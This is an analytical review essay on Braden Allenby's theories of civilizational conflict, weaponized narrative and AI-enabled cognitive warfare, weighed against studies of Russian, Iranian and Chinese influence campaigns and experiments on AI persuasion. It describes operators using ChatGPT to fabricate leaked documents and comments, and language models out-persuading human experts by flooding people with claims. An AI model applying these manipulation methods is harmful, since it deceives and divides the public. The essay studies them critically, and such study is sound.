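# Braden Allenby on AI-enabled cognitive warfare and civilizational conflict

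## Allenby and the idea of civilizational conflict, 2015–2016

Braden Allenby is an American engineer, lawyer and ethicist at Arizona State University (ASU). Since 2015 he has argued that rivals of the United States attack its beliefs, institutions and identity rather than its armed forces. He first called this "civilizational conflict", a rivalry in which whole societies, including their finance, culture, institutions and beliefs, are both the target and the means of attack. In later work he added that artificial intelligence makes such attacks cheaper and more precise.

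Allenby came to the study of war from industry and environmental engineering. According to his ASU College of Law biography, he has degrees in law, economics and environmental sciences. He directed energy and environmental systems at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, from 1995 to 1997, and came to ASU in 2004 from AT&T, where he was vice president for environment, health and safety. Much of his earlier work was in industrial ecology, which studies the flows of material and energy through an economy. In 2011 he and Dan Sarewitz published *The Techno-Human Condition*, a book on how technologies and the people who use them change one another. He carried the habit of treating a country as a single system into his writing on conflict. In *White Paper on Weaponized Narrative*, a paper on the use of stories to undermine an adversary, Allenby (2017)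 describes individuals, institutions and cultures alike as "information processing mechanisms" and argues that they function differently when the information around them changes.

### The vocabulary and a missing definition

An influence operation is an organised, often covert campaign to change what a population believes or does. For example, a government might run a few hundred fake social media accounts to discredit a foreign candidate. An asymmetric strategy is a way of fighting a stronger opponent by avoiding its strengths and exploiting its weaknesses, as guerrillas do when they ambush supply trucks instead of tanks. Influence operations are often part of an asymmetric strategy because fake accounts cost far less than aircraft carriers, but strong states run them too.

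Cognitive warfare is the wider field's name for efforts to gain advantage by changing how an opponent's people perceive, think and decide. Allenby uses his own terms instead. Frank Hoffman, a retired National Defense University scholar, surveyed the literature in Small Wars Journal's *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (2025) and found no accepted definition of the term and no agreement that a "cognitive domain" exists. Congress then ordered the Pentagon to produce a definition by 31 March 2026. In September, the security researcher Robert Green reported in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026) that the deadline had passed without a public definition.

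In *Cognitive Warfare*, Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), three researchers with ties to the US Air Force and the University of Colorado, define the term as "a sustained and adaptive contest over human decision-making" in which each side seeks advantage by shaping or disrupting how the other perceives, interprets, judges and acts. They build on the OODA loop, a US Air Force colonel's model of decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Some attacks disrupt the cycle within minutes or days, for instance by flooding a command staff with false reports during an emergency. Others work over weeks to years and change what people find credible, so that the next emergency does more damage. By this definition, an attack succeeds when the target decides later or worse, regardless of how many people saw the message. This is a stricter test than counting views, but the researchers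 apply it only to a crisis in a fictional country called Norland.

Others define cognitive warfare differently. Green thinks the decision-centred definitions leave out the mechanism, which for him is the use of personal data to profile people and tailor messages to each of them, unlike propaganda, which sends a crowd the same message. Giordano (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, includes technologies that act directly on the nervous system. Hoffman's final definition covers improving the judgment of one's own leaders as well as degrading the enemy's, which would make some officer training a form of cognitive warfare. With the term defined this loosely, it is hard to see how anyone could measure whether a country is winning.

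Allenby's idea of civilizational conflict is broader than most of these, since it would include sabotage of a stock exchange even if nobody's beliefs changed.

### The argument of 2015

Allenby set out the idea of civilizational conflict in *The paradox of dominance* (2015), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He argues that American superiority in conventional arms, meaning all but nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, has forced potential competitors to look for asymmetric responses. The paradox is that the more completely the United States dominates conventional warfare, the more reason its rivals have to fight in other ways.

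Some of these responses, such as cyberattack, look like mere tactics on their own. Allenby considers them alongside Russian writing on "new generation warfare", which relies mainly on information and psychological pressure, and Chinese writing on "unrestricted warfare", which rejects any distinction between military and non-military means. He calls the combination of these developments with rapid, unpredictable technological change "an arguably new form of warfare".

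Allenby still sees a use for existing military doctrine, because armies need to plan for battles. But he thinks they lack a wider framework for conflict among cultures, within which they would develop and use traditional operations. With such a framework, a commander planning a blockade would have to treat its effects on bond markets and on opinion in allied countries as part of the campaign.

The first step has good support. The Center for Global Security Research's *Winning Conventional Regional Wars Summary* (2024), which reports on a workshop of American and allied officials and specialists, concludes that Russia and China have spent at least 25 years working on the strategic problems that the American way of war poses for them, and have developed strategies for peacetime, crisis and war. Allenby gave the economic reasons two years after the *Bulletin* article, in *The Age of Weaponized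 Narrative, or, Where Have You Gone, Walter Cronkite?*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*. He wrote that information attacks are cheap, favour offence over defence, and carry little risk of a conventional military reply.

But the workshop was about how to win a conventional war against a nuclear-armed opponent, an odd subject if Russia and China had given up on such wars. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, with massed armour and artillery, is further evidence that they have not. This step in the argument holds if read narrowly, as a claim about how rivals deal with American forces, but it is a poor guide to how they treat weaker neighbours.

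The word "arguably" also matters, because the idea that states fight with more than armies is old. Corn's *Peaceful Rise through Unrestricted Warfare* (2010) opens with a passage from the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who wrote in 1954 that fighting power is only one instrument of grand strategy, alongside financial, diplomatic, commercial and "ethical pressure". Allenby concedes in the white paper that the Cold War was partly a cultural and ideological contest. He sees the novelty in the tools, including cyber weapons and AI, and in large, well-organised states that treat a whole society as the battlefield. The case for novelty therefore depends on what the tools can do, and in 2015 he said little about that beyond the general pace of change.

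His 2016 book, *Future Conflict & Emerging Technologies*, is a short introduction to the trends that are changing conflict. CSPO, the ASU research centre that published it, says in *The Future of Conflict* that terrorist groups and corporations now compete for global power with tools that once belonged only to national governments, and that the book covers subjects from Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine to cyber conflict and autonomous lethal robots. Allenby had already shown an interest in armed groups in the 2015 article, which lists Islamic State among its keywords.

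The book also dealt with law and manpower. In an interview for The State Press' *ASU professor explores the technological future of military conflict* (2016), Allenby asked whether planting software in the American financial system that could destroy its transaction data is already an attack on the country, and if not, when it becomes one. He held that the laws of war, most of which date from the first half of the twentieth century, would have to change. He also suggested drafting older people. He reasoned that modern conflict needs cyber and robotics experts more than it needs fit twenty-year-olds, and that a draft would make civilians pay attention to what their military does.

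Allenby's question about the planted software is the right one, but he did not answer it. A theory that counts finance and culture as battlefields needs a way to tell an attack from ordinary competition. Otherwise, every trade dispute and exported film would count as an act of conflict.

### How this differs from Huntington

The phrase "civilizational conflict" recalls Samuel Huntington, the Harvard political scientist who predicted in 1993 that "the clash of civilizations will dominate global politics". The New Republic's *Samuel Huntington’s Great Idea Was Totally Wrong* summarises his thesis that countries belong together by civilization, with its shared history and language, more than by political system or level of development. Foreign Policy Association's *Terrorism is not a Clash of Civilizations, but a Clash of Time* quotes the hypothesis at length, including the often forgotten point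 that nation states would remain the most powerful actors.

Huntington uses culture to explain who fights whom and why. Allenby attributes the conflict to military imbalance and uses "civilizational" to describe its breadth. His belligerents are mostly states with ordinary strategic aims, and a state could wage civilizational conflict against a neighbour that shares its religion and much of its history. Russia's campaign against Ukraine, one of his standard examples, roughly fits that description. The contrast with Huntington is clear from the two arguments, but Allenby does not draw it in his 2017 white paper, which repeats the argument about American dominance and asymmetric responses and never mentions Huntington.

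However, he does not fully separate the two senses. The 2015 article refers to conflict "among cultures". The white paper describes Ukraine as a society "already weakened along civilizational lines", with an east inclined towards Russia and a west inclined towards Europe, which is very close to Huntington's use of the word. Allenby also includes the Russian, Chinese and Islamist rejection of "universal values" among the trends behind the new form of conflict. In his account, attackers exploit cultural differences, and at times those differences also seem to motivate them.

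### Two doctrines that may not be doctrines

The second step of the 2015 argument relies on a Russian text and a Chinese text, which Allenby called "emerging strategic doctrines". In military usage, a doctrine is guidance that an institution has adopted, and neither text clearly fits that definition.

*Unrestricted Warfare* is a 1999 book by Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, two colonels in China's People's Liberation Army. A later article in *Small Wars Journal* calls it a "thought piece". Carter and Shives, who write from the US Naval Postgraduate School, list the book with Sun Tzu and Mao among the influences on Chinese strategic culture, but they identify the institutional doctrine as the "Three Warfares", the use of public opinion, psychology and law as instruments of conflict. In his white paper of June 2017, Allenby quoted the two colonels by name and warned readers against an American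 edition subtitled *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*, which he said distorted the original. The shorter version in *Issues in Science and Technology* does not mention the colonels and says only that China "has adopted" unrestricted warfare, a claim for which neither version gives evidence.

In February 2013 a Russian military newspaper printed a speech by General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff, in which he said that non-military means had in many cases "exceeded the power of force of weapons in their effectiveness". Robert Coalson of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty translated the speech, and Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia, posted the translation on his blog in 2014 under a title containing the words "Gerasimov Doctrine". Allenby's white paper cites that blog post as its source for the speech. A year after the white paper appeared, Galeotti (2018) withdrew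 the phrase. He explained that he had wanted a snappy title and had said at the time that it was a placeholder. He added that Gerasimov was "no theoretician" and that the doctrine did not exist.

The Automatic Ballpoint blog post *There is no ‘new way of war’* (2018), which quotes Galeotti's journal article on the affair, points out that Gerasimov was describing Russia's view of Western practice. He believed that outside propaganda and subversion could wreck a thriving state within months, and that Western governments already worked this way. Galeotti accepts that Moscow uses these means with more enthusiasm and less restraint than others do, but he sees feuding interests and improvisation rather than the disciplined plan that the word "doctrine" suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) treats Gerasimov's ideas as an operational concept that served an older policy, formulated by Yevgeny Primakov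 in the 1990s, of refusing to accept a world run by Washington. It adds that the Western preoccupation with hybrid tactics hides how much Russia still relies on military power.

These objections apply less to Allenby's 2015 article than to his 2017 texts, because its abstract used the term "new generation warfare", which does come from Russian writers. Hoffman recounts that influential military writers in Russia noted the superiority of Western arms around 2010 and called for asymmetric approaches, then proposed a "new generation" of war dominated by information and psychological pressure. Allenby's argument also begins with Western military superiority and the asymmetric response to it. However, the Russian writings are arguments in the professional literature and do not prove state policy. Militaire Spectator also cautions that Western labels for Russian strategy often have a different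 meaning when they appear in the Russian military lexicon.

If neither text is state doctrine, Allenby can no longer quote a colonel or a general to show that Beijing or Moscow has redefined war. He has to show it from conduct, case by case, and each case could also be explained by opportunism, bureaucratic rivalry, or the ordinary meddling of great powers. The incentive he describes still exists, since it follows from the military balance regardless of what anyone has written. But he loses the evidence that the two governments have turned that incentive into a plan against entire societies.

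Current Chinese writing restores part of that evidence. It has many authors and government support, which makes it much better evidence of official interest than a single book from 1999. According to Hoffman, PLA authors began to discuss a cognitive domain as early as 2002 and wrote much more about it from 2014. They now use the term "cognitive domain operations", which one group of authors defines as operations that take the human brain as the main combat space and use fear, anxiety and suspicion to break the enemy's will to fight. Researchers from China's psychological warfare unit have called for faster work on synthetic voice technology and on software that tracks the mood of internet users. American intelligence assessments covered the subject in 2022 and 2024.

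Chinese writing on cognitive warfare does not support this reading of *Unrestricted Warfare*. Hoffman thinks some Taiwanese scholars are wrong to classify cognitive warfare as "unrestricted warfare". The Chinese concept is also narrower than Allenby's. Much of the writing concerns commanders and political leaders in wartime, some of it treats cognitive attack as a companion to physical destruction, and little of it deals with finance. A 2022 party textbook is closer to Allenby's idea. GIS Reports' *Inside China's cognitive warfare strategy* quotes its warning that unless China guides foreign publics, others could "preemptively seize discursive power". The textbook carries the authority of the party's propaganda department and its national security commission, which the two colonels who wrote *Unrestricted Warfare* never had. However, it expresses a wish to win foreigners over, which falls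 well short of a plan to break their societies.

Official interest in such operations does not mean they succeed. Taiwan is their most obvious target, and according to Hoffman's summary of research from the centre its government set up to counter Chinese narratives, Beijing's efforts there had not been very effective.

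## Weaponized narrative and Russia, 2017

In 2015 Allenby had said little about how to attack a society's beliefs. He described a method in January 2017, while the CIA and Congress were examining Russian meddling in the previous year's presidential election. He and Joel Garreau, a former Washington Post journalist who taught at ASU's law school, introduced the term "weaponized narrative" in Defense One's *Weaponized Narrative Is the New Battlespace*. It meant undermining an opponent's "civilization, identity, and will" with stories that generate complexity, confusion and social division. They argued that stealth aircraft and special forces were not the answer if a rival could control an American election.

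ASU News announced in April that Allenby and Garreau were setting up a Weaponized Narrative Initiative with the think tank New America, under the university's Center on the Future of War. It was to have research and operations directorates, and it drew on academics who had served in the Marine Corps and the Air Force. Allenby, who called the new methods "Propaganda 3.0", spoke about them at a Washington conference attended by officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and the White House. ASU's Threatcasting Lab, which studies future threats, later held a workshop on how weaponized narrative might develop. Its report, *Information Disorder Machines*, warned of machines that could harm individuals and organisations.

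### The definition and its limits

Allenby revised the definition twice during 2017. In the June white paper, he described weaponized narrative as the use of "disinformation, fake news, social media" and other information technology to create stories that subvert an adversary's institutions, identity, civilization and will. In his summer essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he dropped disinformation and fake news from the opening of the definition. A true story can therefore qualify if someone spreads it to divide an enemy, as a hacker might with genuine stolen emails.

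Allenby uses "narrative" to mean the stories from which people take their identity. His simplest example is an advertisement that told young Americans they belonged to "the Pepsi Generation". Quoting the media expert Tim Wu, he points out that Pepsi noticed their existing desire for liberation and sold them an image of themselves.

The essay excludes commercial stories like this one, although attackers can borrow the technique. It also excludes stories that a government tells its own public to gain or keep power, such as Vladimir Putin's use of "Mother Russia" at home. Allenby admits that one story can be used both abroad and at home. Russian talk of "Novorossiya", the idea that Ukraine is an integral part of greater Russia, eased the 2014 invasion and also supported the government's standing at home. His definition of weaponized narrative covers the story's use in Donetsk but not in Moscow.

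Allenby separates tactical from strategic uses of weaponized narrative. Tactical use supports a particular conflict, as Russian stories did during the invasion of Ukraine. Strategic use weakens a powerful adversary over years until it can no longer interfere with the attacker's plans, and his example is Russian meddling in American and European elections. He also uses the two words to distinguish a tool from a plan. In that sense, a troll farm (an office of people paid to post under false identities) and the timed release of stolen emails before an election are tactics, while the long-term subversion of the Baltic states is a strategy. Russia's conduct in 2016 is therefore strategic in the first sense and tactical in the second.

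Calvin Peterson, a US Air Force major, tried to make Allenby's definition usable for officers. In his Air University master's thesis, *Weaponized Narrative* (2018), he sorted its wording into medium, method and intent, which correspond to the means, ways and ends of American strategy teaching. He objected that the list of media was arbitrary and would date quickly, and he thought Allenby had confused readers by splitting the method between two parts of the sentence. Peterson's shorter version defines weaponized narrative as using stories "to foment political and social schisms" in order to undermine an opponent's institutions, identity or will.

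The new wording is clearer, but Peterson cut "complexity" and "confusion", the words that connect the definition to Allenby's explanation of why such attacks work. His definition also still relies on intent, which he concedes is hard to assess, since an attacker can attach a campaign to opinions that people already hold sincerely. The same post about police violence could be a weaponized narrative if a Russian operator wrote it and ordinary politics if an American did.

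### From overload to division

Allenby's explanation begins with the amount of information. He cites an estimate that in 2014 Facebook users shared nearly 2.5 million pieces of content every minute. When people and institutions get more information than they can process, their old stories no longer help them make sense of the world. His examples are a Bedouin teenager who has just arrived in Cairo and an older, traditional American in the rural South who never went to college.

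People in that position look for a simpler story about who they are. Those who identify mainly with a state tend to choose nationalism and a lost golden age, while those who identify with a faith or culture choose fundamentalism. Because their identity now depends on the new story, they defend it emotionally, and contrary facts strengthen their belief in it. Allenby's example is Russia, where he thinks poverty and corruption have made the narrative of national greatness more important to people. He cites no experiment for this step, although the rest of the argument depends on it.

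Communities then no longer agree on how to judge what is true. Their members judge a claim by whether it fits the group's story and treat outsiders as morally unfit. Allenby sees this across the political spectrum, with some on the left rejecting vaccines and genetically modified crops and some on the right rejecting climate science and evolution. Institutions suffer too, because their tasks grow more complex while their staff and the public become more attached to simple answers.

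An attacker can exploit existing divisions by feeding each community material that confirms its story and its fear of the others. Creating doubt about the press or the security agencies is enough, even without a coherent alternative. Allenby states explicitly that the Russians were "adeptly taking advantage" of divisions in the United States and Ukraine that they had not created.

That claim is more careful than the one he and Garreau made in January, when they wrote that the process "was clear" in Ukraine, in Brexit and in the American election. It is also harder to test, because a researcher would have to measure how much Russia widened divisions that already existed, and Allenby proposes no way to do this. He also grants that the United States has been as bitterly divided before, notably in the decades before the Civil War. Social media did not exist then, so deep division can arise without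 information overload. He replies that several trends in technology, psychology and geopolitics are now converging, and that none of them looks likely to reverse.

### The end of the Enlightenment

Allenby fits this mechanism into a larger thesis about the Enlightenment, the movement of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries that put observation and reason above religious and traditional authority. In his view, it "succeeded spectacularly", producing science, wealth and technology that have made the world too complex for the Enlightenment's own institutions, which assume an informed citizen who can weigh facts. He and Garreau argued that the volume of information now overwhelms every individual mind, and that power is moving to whoever understands narrative, whether a state, a corporation or a religious community.

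Allenby and Garreau thought the likely political beneficiary was soft authoritarianism. It relies more on managed expectations and narrative than on open violence and total censorship. Older dictatorships needed large security forces and control of all information, while a modern ruler can keep communities isolated and play them off against each other, with some real popular support. They presented this as plausible rather than certain, and called the end of the age of the individual "a reasonable hypothesis".

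Allenby considers the United States the most exposed country because it is the leading Enlightenment power. Its founders built it on applied rationality, the balance of power and individual rights, so an attack on shared reasoning threatens the basis of the state. Its laws also draw firm lines between military and civilian functions and between public and private bodies. A campaign that combines a foreign intelligence service, criminal hackers and a privately owned platform crosses these lines, and no single American agency is responsible for answering it. He also thinks Americans have been losing confidence in their national story since the Vietnam War.

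Allenby's point about legal boundaries is the most convincing, because it identifies a specific weakness that other governments could check for in their own systems. His claim that the United States is uniquely vulnerable is much weaker, because he does not compare it with other democracies. His own list of disrupted societies includes Britain, France, Poland, Hungary, Turkey and Indonesia, most of which have a different constitutional history.

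### A rival explanation

In *Epistemic Crisis*, Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, tested technological explanations of the crisis. His team analysed four million stories about American politics published from April 2015 to January 2018. They mapped which sites linked to one another and which sites the same people shared on Twitter. Right-wing sites formed an insular cluster centred on Fox News and Breitbart. The other sites, from the Wall Street Journal to left-wing activist sites, formed a single connected network in which the New York Times, CNN and the Washington Post received the most attention.

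Benkler argues that technology would have produced a more even pattern across left and right, since both use the same platforms. If anything, it should have affected the left more, because Republicans do better among older people, who use social media less. He adds that polarization began before the internet and has since been stronger among the people who are least online.

Benkler's own explanation is commercial and political. From the 1960s, new television channels and then cable and satellite made it profitable to serve one section of the public instead of trying to please everyone. The backlash against the civil rights and women's movements supplied a large audience of alienated white Christian conservatives. In 1987 regulators repealed the fairness doctrine, which had required broadcasters to give opponents time to respond. Rush Limbaugh's talk show went national the next year, and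 Fox News followed in 1996. In what Benkler calls a "propaganda feedback loop", outlets on the right then competed to confirm what their audience believed, and the audience abandoned those that contradicted it.

He sees a general loss of trust in institutions behind this. In surveys, the share of Americans who trusted the federal government fell from 77% in 1964 to 28% in 1980, then more slowly to 19% by 2014–2017. He attributes the current crisis mainly to economic insecurity, which nationalist politicians turned into anxiety about race, ethnicity and masculinity.

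The timing is the strongest evidence here against Allenby's argument, because most of the fall in trust happened decades before Facebook existed and the number of posts per minute cannot explain it. The asymmetry between left and right is a weaker objection to his argument than to theories about social media bubbles. He expected overwhelmed people to turn mostly to faith-based and culturally conservative stories, which would affect the right more. He could also reply that cable television itself increased the amount of information. But in Benkler's account, the extra channels mattered because they made it profitable to serve one angry audience, whether or not anyone felt overwhelmed.

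Benkler's data cover only the United States, and he accepts that technology may have played a larger part elsewhere. He and Allenby describe much the same result, a community that judges claims by whether they fit its own story. They disagree about what produced it, but in both accounts Russia became involved only late in the process.

### What Russia achieved in 2016

Allenby made his boldest claim about Russian success in *World Wide Weird*, a 2021 essay for the same journal. He described reflexive control, a 1970s Soviet theory of feeding people information so that they freely choose what the controller wants. The Soviets found it hard to put into practice. Allenby wrote that in 2016 Russia appears to have gained such control of "at least some American voters across the political spectrum", thanks to social media, bots and better knowledge of how people decide.

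His evidence is thin. In the 2017 essay he treated a chant of "Russia is our friend!" by a small far-right crowd in Charlottesville, Virginia, as a measure of Moscow's success, but the chant shows only that these protesters liked Russia. One of Peterson's cases is better evidence. Russian operators ran two Facebook pages, one for Texan nationalists and one for American Muslims, and used them to call opposing demonstrations at the same place in Houston in 2016. The people who came thought they were acting on their own convictions, which is what reflexive control requires. The case shows that Russia could get some people to demonstrate, but not that it could determine how they voted.

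*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, by Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), is the best test of the wider effect. The Internet Research Agency was the Russian organisation behind many of the false American accounts. YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account details, first in April 2016 and again just before the election, and asked them afterwards about their vote. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

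They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one such post on Twitter, but exposure was concentrated in a small group. In the panel, 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, respondents had an average of about 4 Russian posts a day in their feeds (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

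Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure to Russian posts and changes in people's opinions on eight election issues or in how far apart they thought the candidates were. To estimate the effect on votes, they compared people's actual exposure with a simulation in which nobody saw any Russian posts. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

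This makes a large effect on voters very unlikely, but it does not quite rule out a decisive one, because the top of the interval is about the size of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. The data are also observational, so people who saw Russian posts may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The researchers knew what appeared in a feed, but not what its owner read.

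The study also leaves out much of what Russia did. It covers Twitter but not Facebook, where the Houston pages operated, and it omits the emails that Russian hackers stole and released, which reached voters through the ordinary press. A survey of this kind also could not capture how politicians and journalists reacted. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by persuading Americans that it had worked, thereby weakening their trust in elections. If they are right, confident statements that Russia had controlled American voters damaged that trust further.

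The result is mixed for Allenby's claim. An average effect close to zero is compatible with Russia having steered a few individuals, which would be enough to meet his "at least some." But exposure on Twitter was concentrated at one end of the political spectrum, and a claim about a few individuals gives little support to a theory about the survival of a civilization.

### Two campaigns in 2026

Newer campaigns show more clearly what AI adds. In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian and an Iranian operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russians ran a fake research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under an invented director called Mia Clark. They hired local people who apparently did not know who employed them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees seem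 to have produced much of the institute's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

The group's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, but it also intervened in local disputes. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a recording the group released in May, during anti-government protests in Bolivia. A supposed employee of the state water company warned in the recording that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. The incident fits Allenby's description of an attacker who exploits an existing conflict.

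The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the US-Iran conflict in about a dozen outlets. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, and one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The Iranians used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

On OpenAI's six-point impact scale, the Russian campaign scored 5 and the Iranian one 4, while most of the campaigns it tracks score 1 or 2. The scale measures how far a campaign spreads. An official denial shows that a government thought a rumour worth answering, but not how many people believed it. Both operations owed much of their reach to old methods, namely a front organisation with real staff and articles in real publications. OpenAI said they closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the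 work made easier.

Exploiting a real grievance does not guarantee that a campaign will spread either. In another 2026 report, OpenAI described a China-linked campaign that tried to amplify Americans' genuine and widespread worries about data centres and energy prices. The company found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

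## AI, individual manipulation and China, 2018–2023

In 2017, Allenby described attackers targeting whole communities. In slides for a May 2018 conference at ASU's law school, he applied the idea to individuals, sketching how a state could use AI to map each person's personality and then reshape it (Allenby, 2018). Two months earlier, newspapers had reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Allenby described his scenario as the same operation "at state level with state resources".

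### A map of personalities

Allenby treats identity as a product of cultural values, psychological traits, the narratives people have absorbed and their environment. Each trait is one dimension of a space, and each person occupies a region of it, which he calls a hypervolume. The first step is to build and understand this space. The second is to fill it with data on hundreds of millions of people, much of it scraped from the web, and train AI to find the shapes that an adversary could exploit. The third is to use behavioural economics and psychology to learn how to change those shapes.

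An example with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose people are scored from 0 to 10 on curiosity, neuroticism (a tendency to worry) and tolerance for uncertainty. Ana's curiosity varies between 3 and 5, her neuroticism between 7 and 9 and her tolerance for uncertainty between 1 and 3, so she occupies a small box in this three-dimensional space. The AI finds that people above 7 on neuroticism and below 3 on tolerance forward rumours of bank failures four times as often as everyone else. Curiosity makes no difference, so only two of the three dimensions define the exploitable region, which Allenby calls a "subvolume". The attacker sends a rumour to Ana and everyone else in that region. Ben, who scores 5 to 7 on neuroticism and 3 to 5 on tolerance, is outside it. In the third step, the attacker sends Ben alarming stories about money for months until he worries more and tolerates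 less doubt, and then sends him the rumour too.

Subvolumes matter because the full space would be almost empty. If an analyst divides each trait into low, medium and high, three traits give 27 cells, with an average of about 50 million Chinese citizens in each. Thirty traits give 3³⁰ cells, or about 206 trillion, roughly 25,000 for every person alive. Hardly anyone would share a cell with another person, so the AI would have to look for patterns in only a few traits at a time.

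The first two steps resemble what advertisers already do. The third is much more ambitious, and Allenby gives no evidence that anyone can deliberately change a stranger's personality. His only support for China's interest in the project is a rhetorical question about whether his audience would bet that China had not already thought of it. Cambridge Analytica is also a weak precedent. Britain's Information Commissioner investigated the company and reported in 2020 that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside its training data, and that some of the company's staff doubted them.

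### The cognitive ecosystem

The scenario requires a system that gathers data on everyone and acts on it. Allenby (2019) argued in *5G, AI, and big data*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that people were already building such a system without recognising it, and he called it "cognitive infrastructure". In his 2021 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he called it the "cognitive ecosystem", meaning the networks of sensors, data, AI, platforms, institutions and people that together perceive, remember, reason and decide.

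The idea depends on Allenby's definition of cognition by its functions, which include perception, learning, reasoning, memory and communication with other cognitive systems. Dictionaries usually define cognition as something a human mind does, but under Allenby's definition a network that combines these functions is cognitive, whether or not any part of it is conscious.

He divides the ecosystem into three overlapping domains. The data economy produces and trades data, for example through payment systems and connected cars. Cognitive infrastructure supplies cognitive functions, as when AI turns a camera image into a name. The third domain consists of institutions and services, including both platforms such as Facebook and WeChat and the psychology and neuroscience research that supports them.

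Allenby takes his model of how the parts combine from Edwin Hutchins, who studied a navy crew navigating without GPS in the 1980s. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, and others recorded them or drew them as lines on a chart, which crossed at the ship's position. No single person or instrument carried out the whole process. Allenby thinks most people now work inside the cognitive ecosystem like this, each pursuing a local goal without seeing what the whole system does.

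He contrasts two learning systems to show when this becomes a problem. General Electric collects sensor data from its jet engines to predict faults, and the airline Emirates used the results to cut unscheduled maintenance by half. One company controls that system, and its customers know what they are getting. Self-driving cars also learn from one another, but insurers, regulators, rival firms and pedestrians all affect the outcome, and none of them is responsible for the effects on jobs or cities.

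The definition is very broad. A nineteenth-century post office, with its clerks and ledgers, also stored and communicated information. Allenby accepts that such systems are old but says their speed, scale and capacity to learn have changed. His figures for their scale are unreliable. In 2019 he cited a forecast of 1 trillion sensors by 2020. In 2021 he put the number at about a billion, spread across at least 25 billion connected objects, which would leave most of those objects without a sensor.

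The navigators also fit poorly with the 2018 scenario, in which a state holds a complete profile of each person and knows how to manipulate them, because no participant in the navigators sees the whole. Both could be true only if one government could take control of all the parts, and Allenby thought China was moving in that direction.

*Infrastructure and the cognitive ecosystem* (Chester and Allenby, 2023) extends the idea to roads, water and power. Its example is Google and Apple maps, which direct much of the traffic using data that road agencies do not have. Chester and Allenby advise infrastructure managers to reorganise around shared information or risk losing control to whoever has the data.

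### Does a personal profile help?

If Allenby's scenario is right, an AI that knows its target should persuade much better than one that does not. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this on 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Each person talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways: they gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations that included personal data, or used a second model to choose the reply most likely to work on that person. The last two methods also used nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party. On average, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more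 than 1 point.

Facts made more difference. A model told to provide information and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one simply told to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Extra training for persuasion also raised the effect of a small open model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, so an attacker would not need the resources of a state.

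Other evidence on profiles is mixed, according to the research review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without that information. But the two differed in both the persuader and the data, so the result can't show how much the profile itself helped. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so inaccurate personality profiles could be worse than none.

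None of these experiments gave the AI the years of detailed behavioural records that Allenby imagined. They show that a basic profile adds little, but not what a much richer one would do.

### AI against experts, and covert persuasion

AI can persuade people very well without a profile of them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included world champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and the best could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a conversation on a different topic, and how much further AI moved it.

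| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage came from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This gives some support to Allenby's 2017 argument about information overload, which doesn't depend on personality profiling, although a conversation of about 14 minutes is very different from the overload of a whole society.

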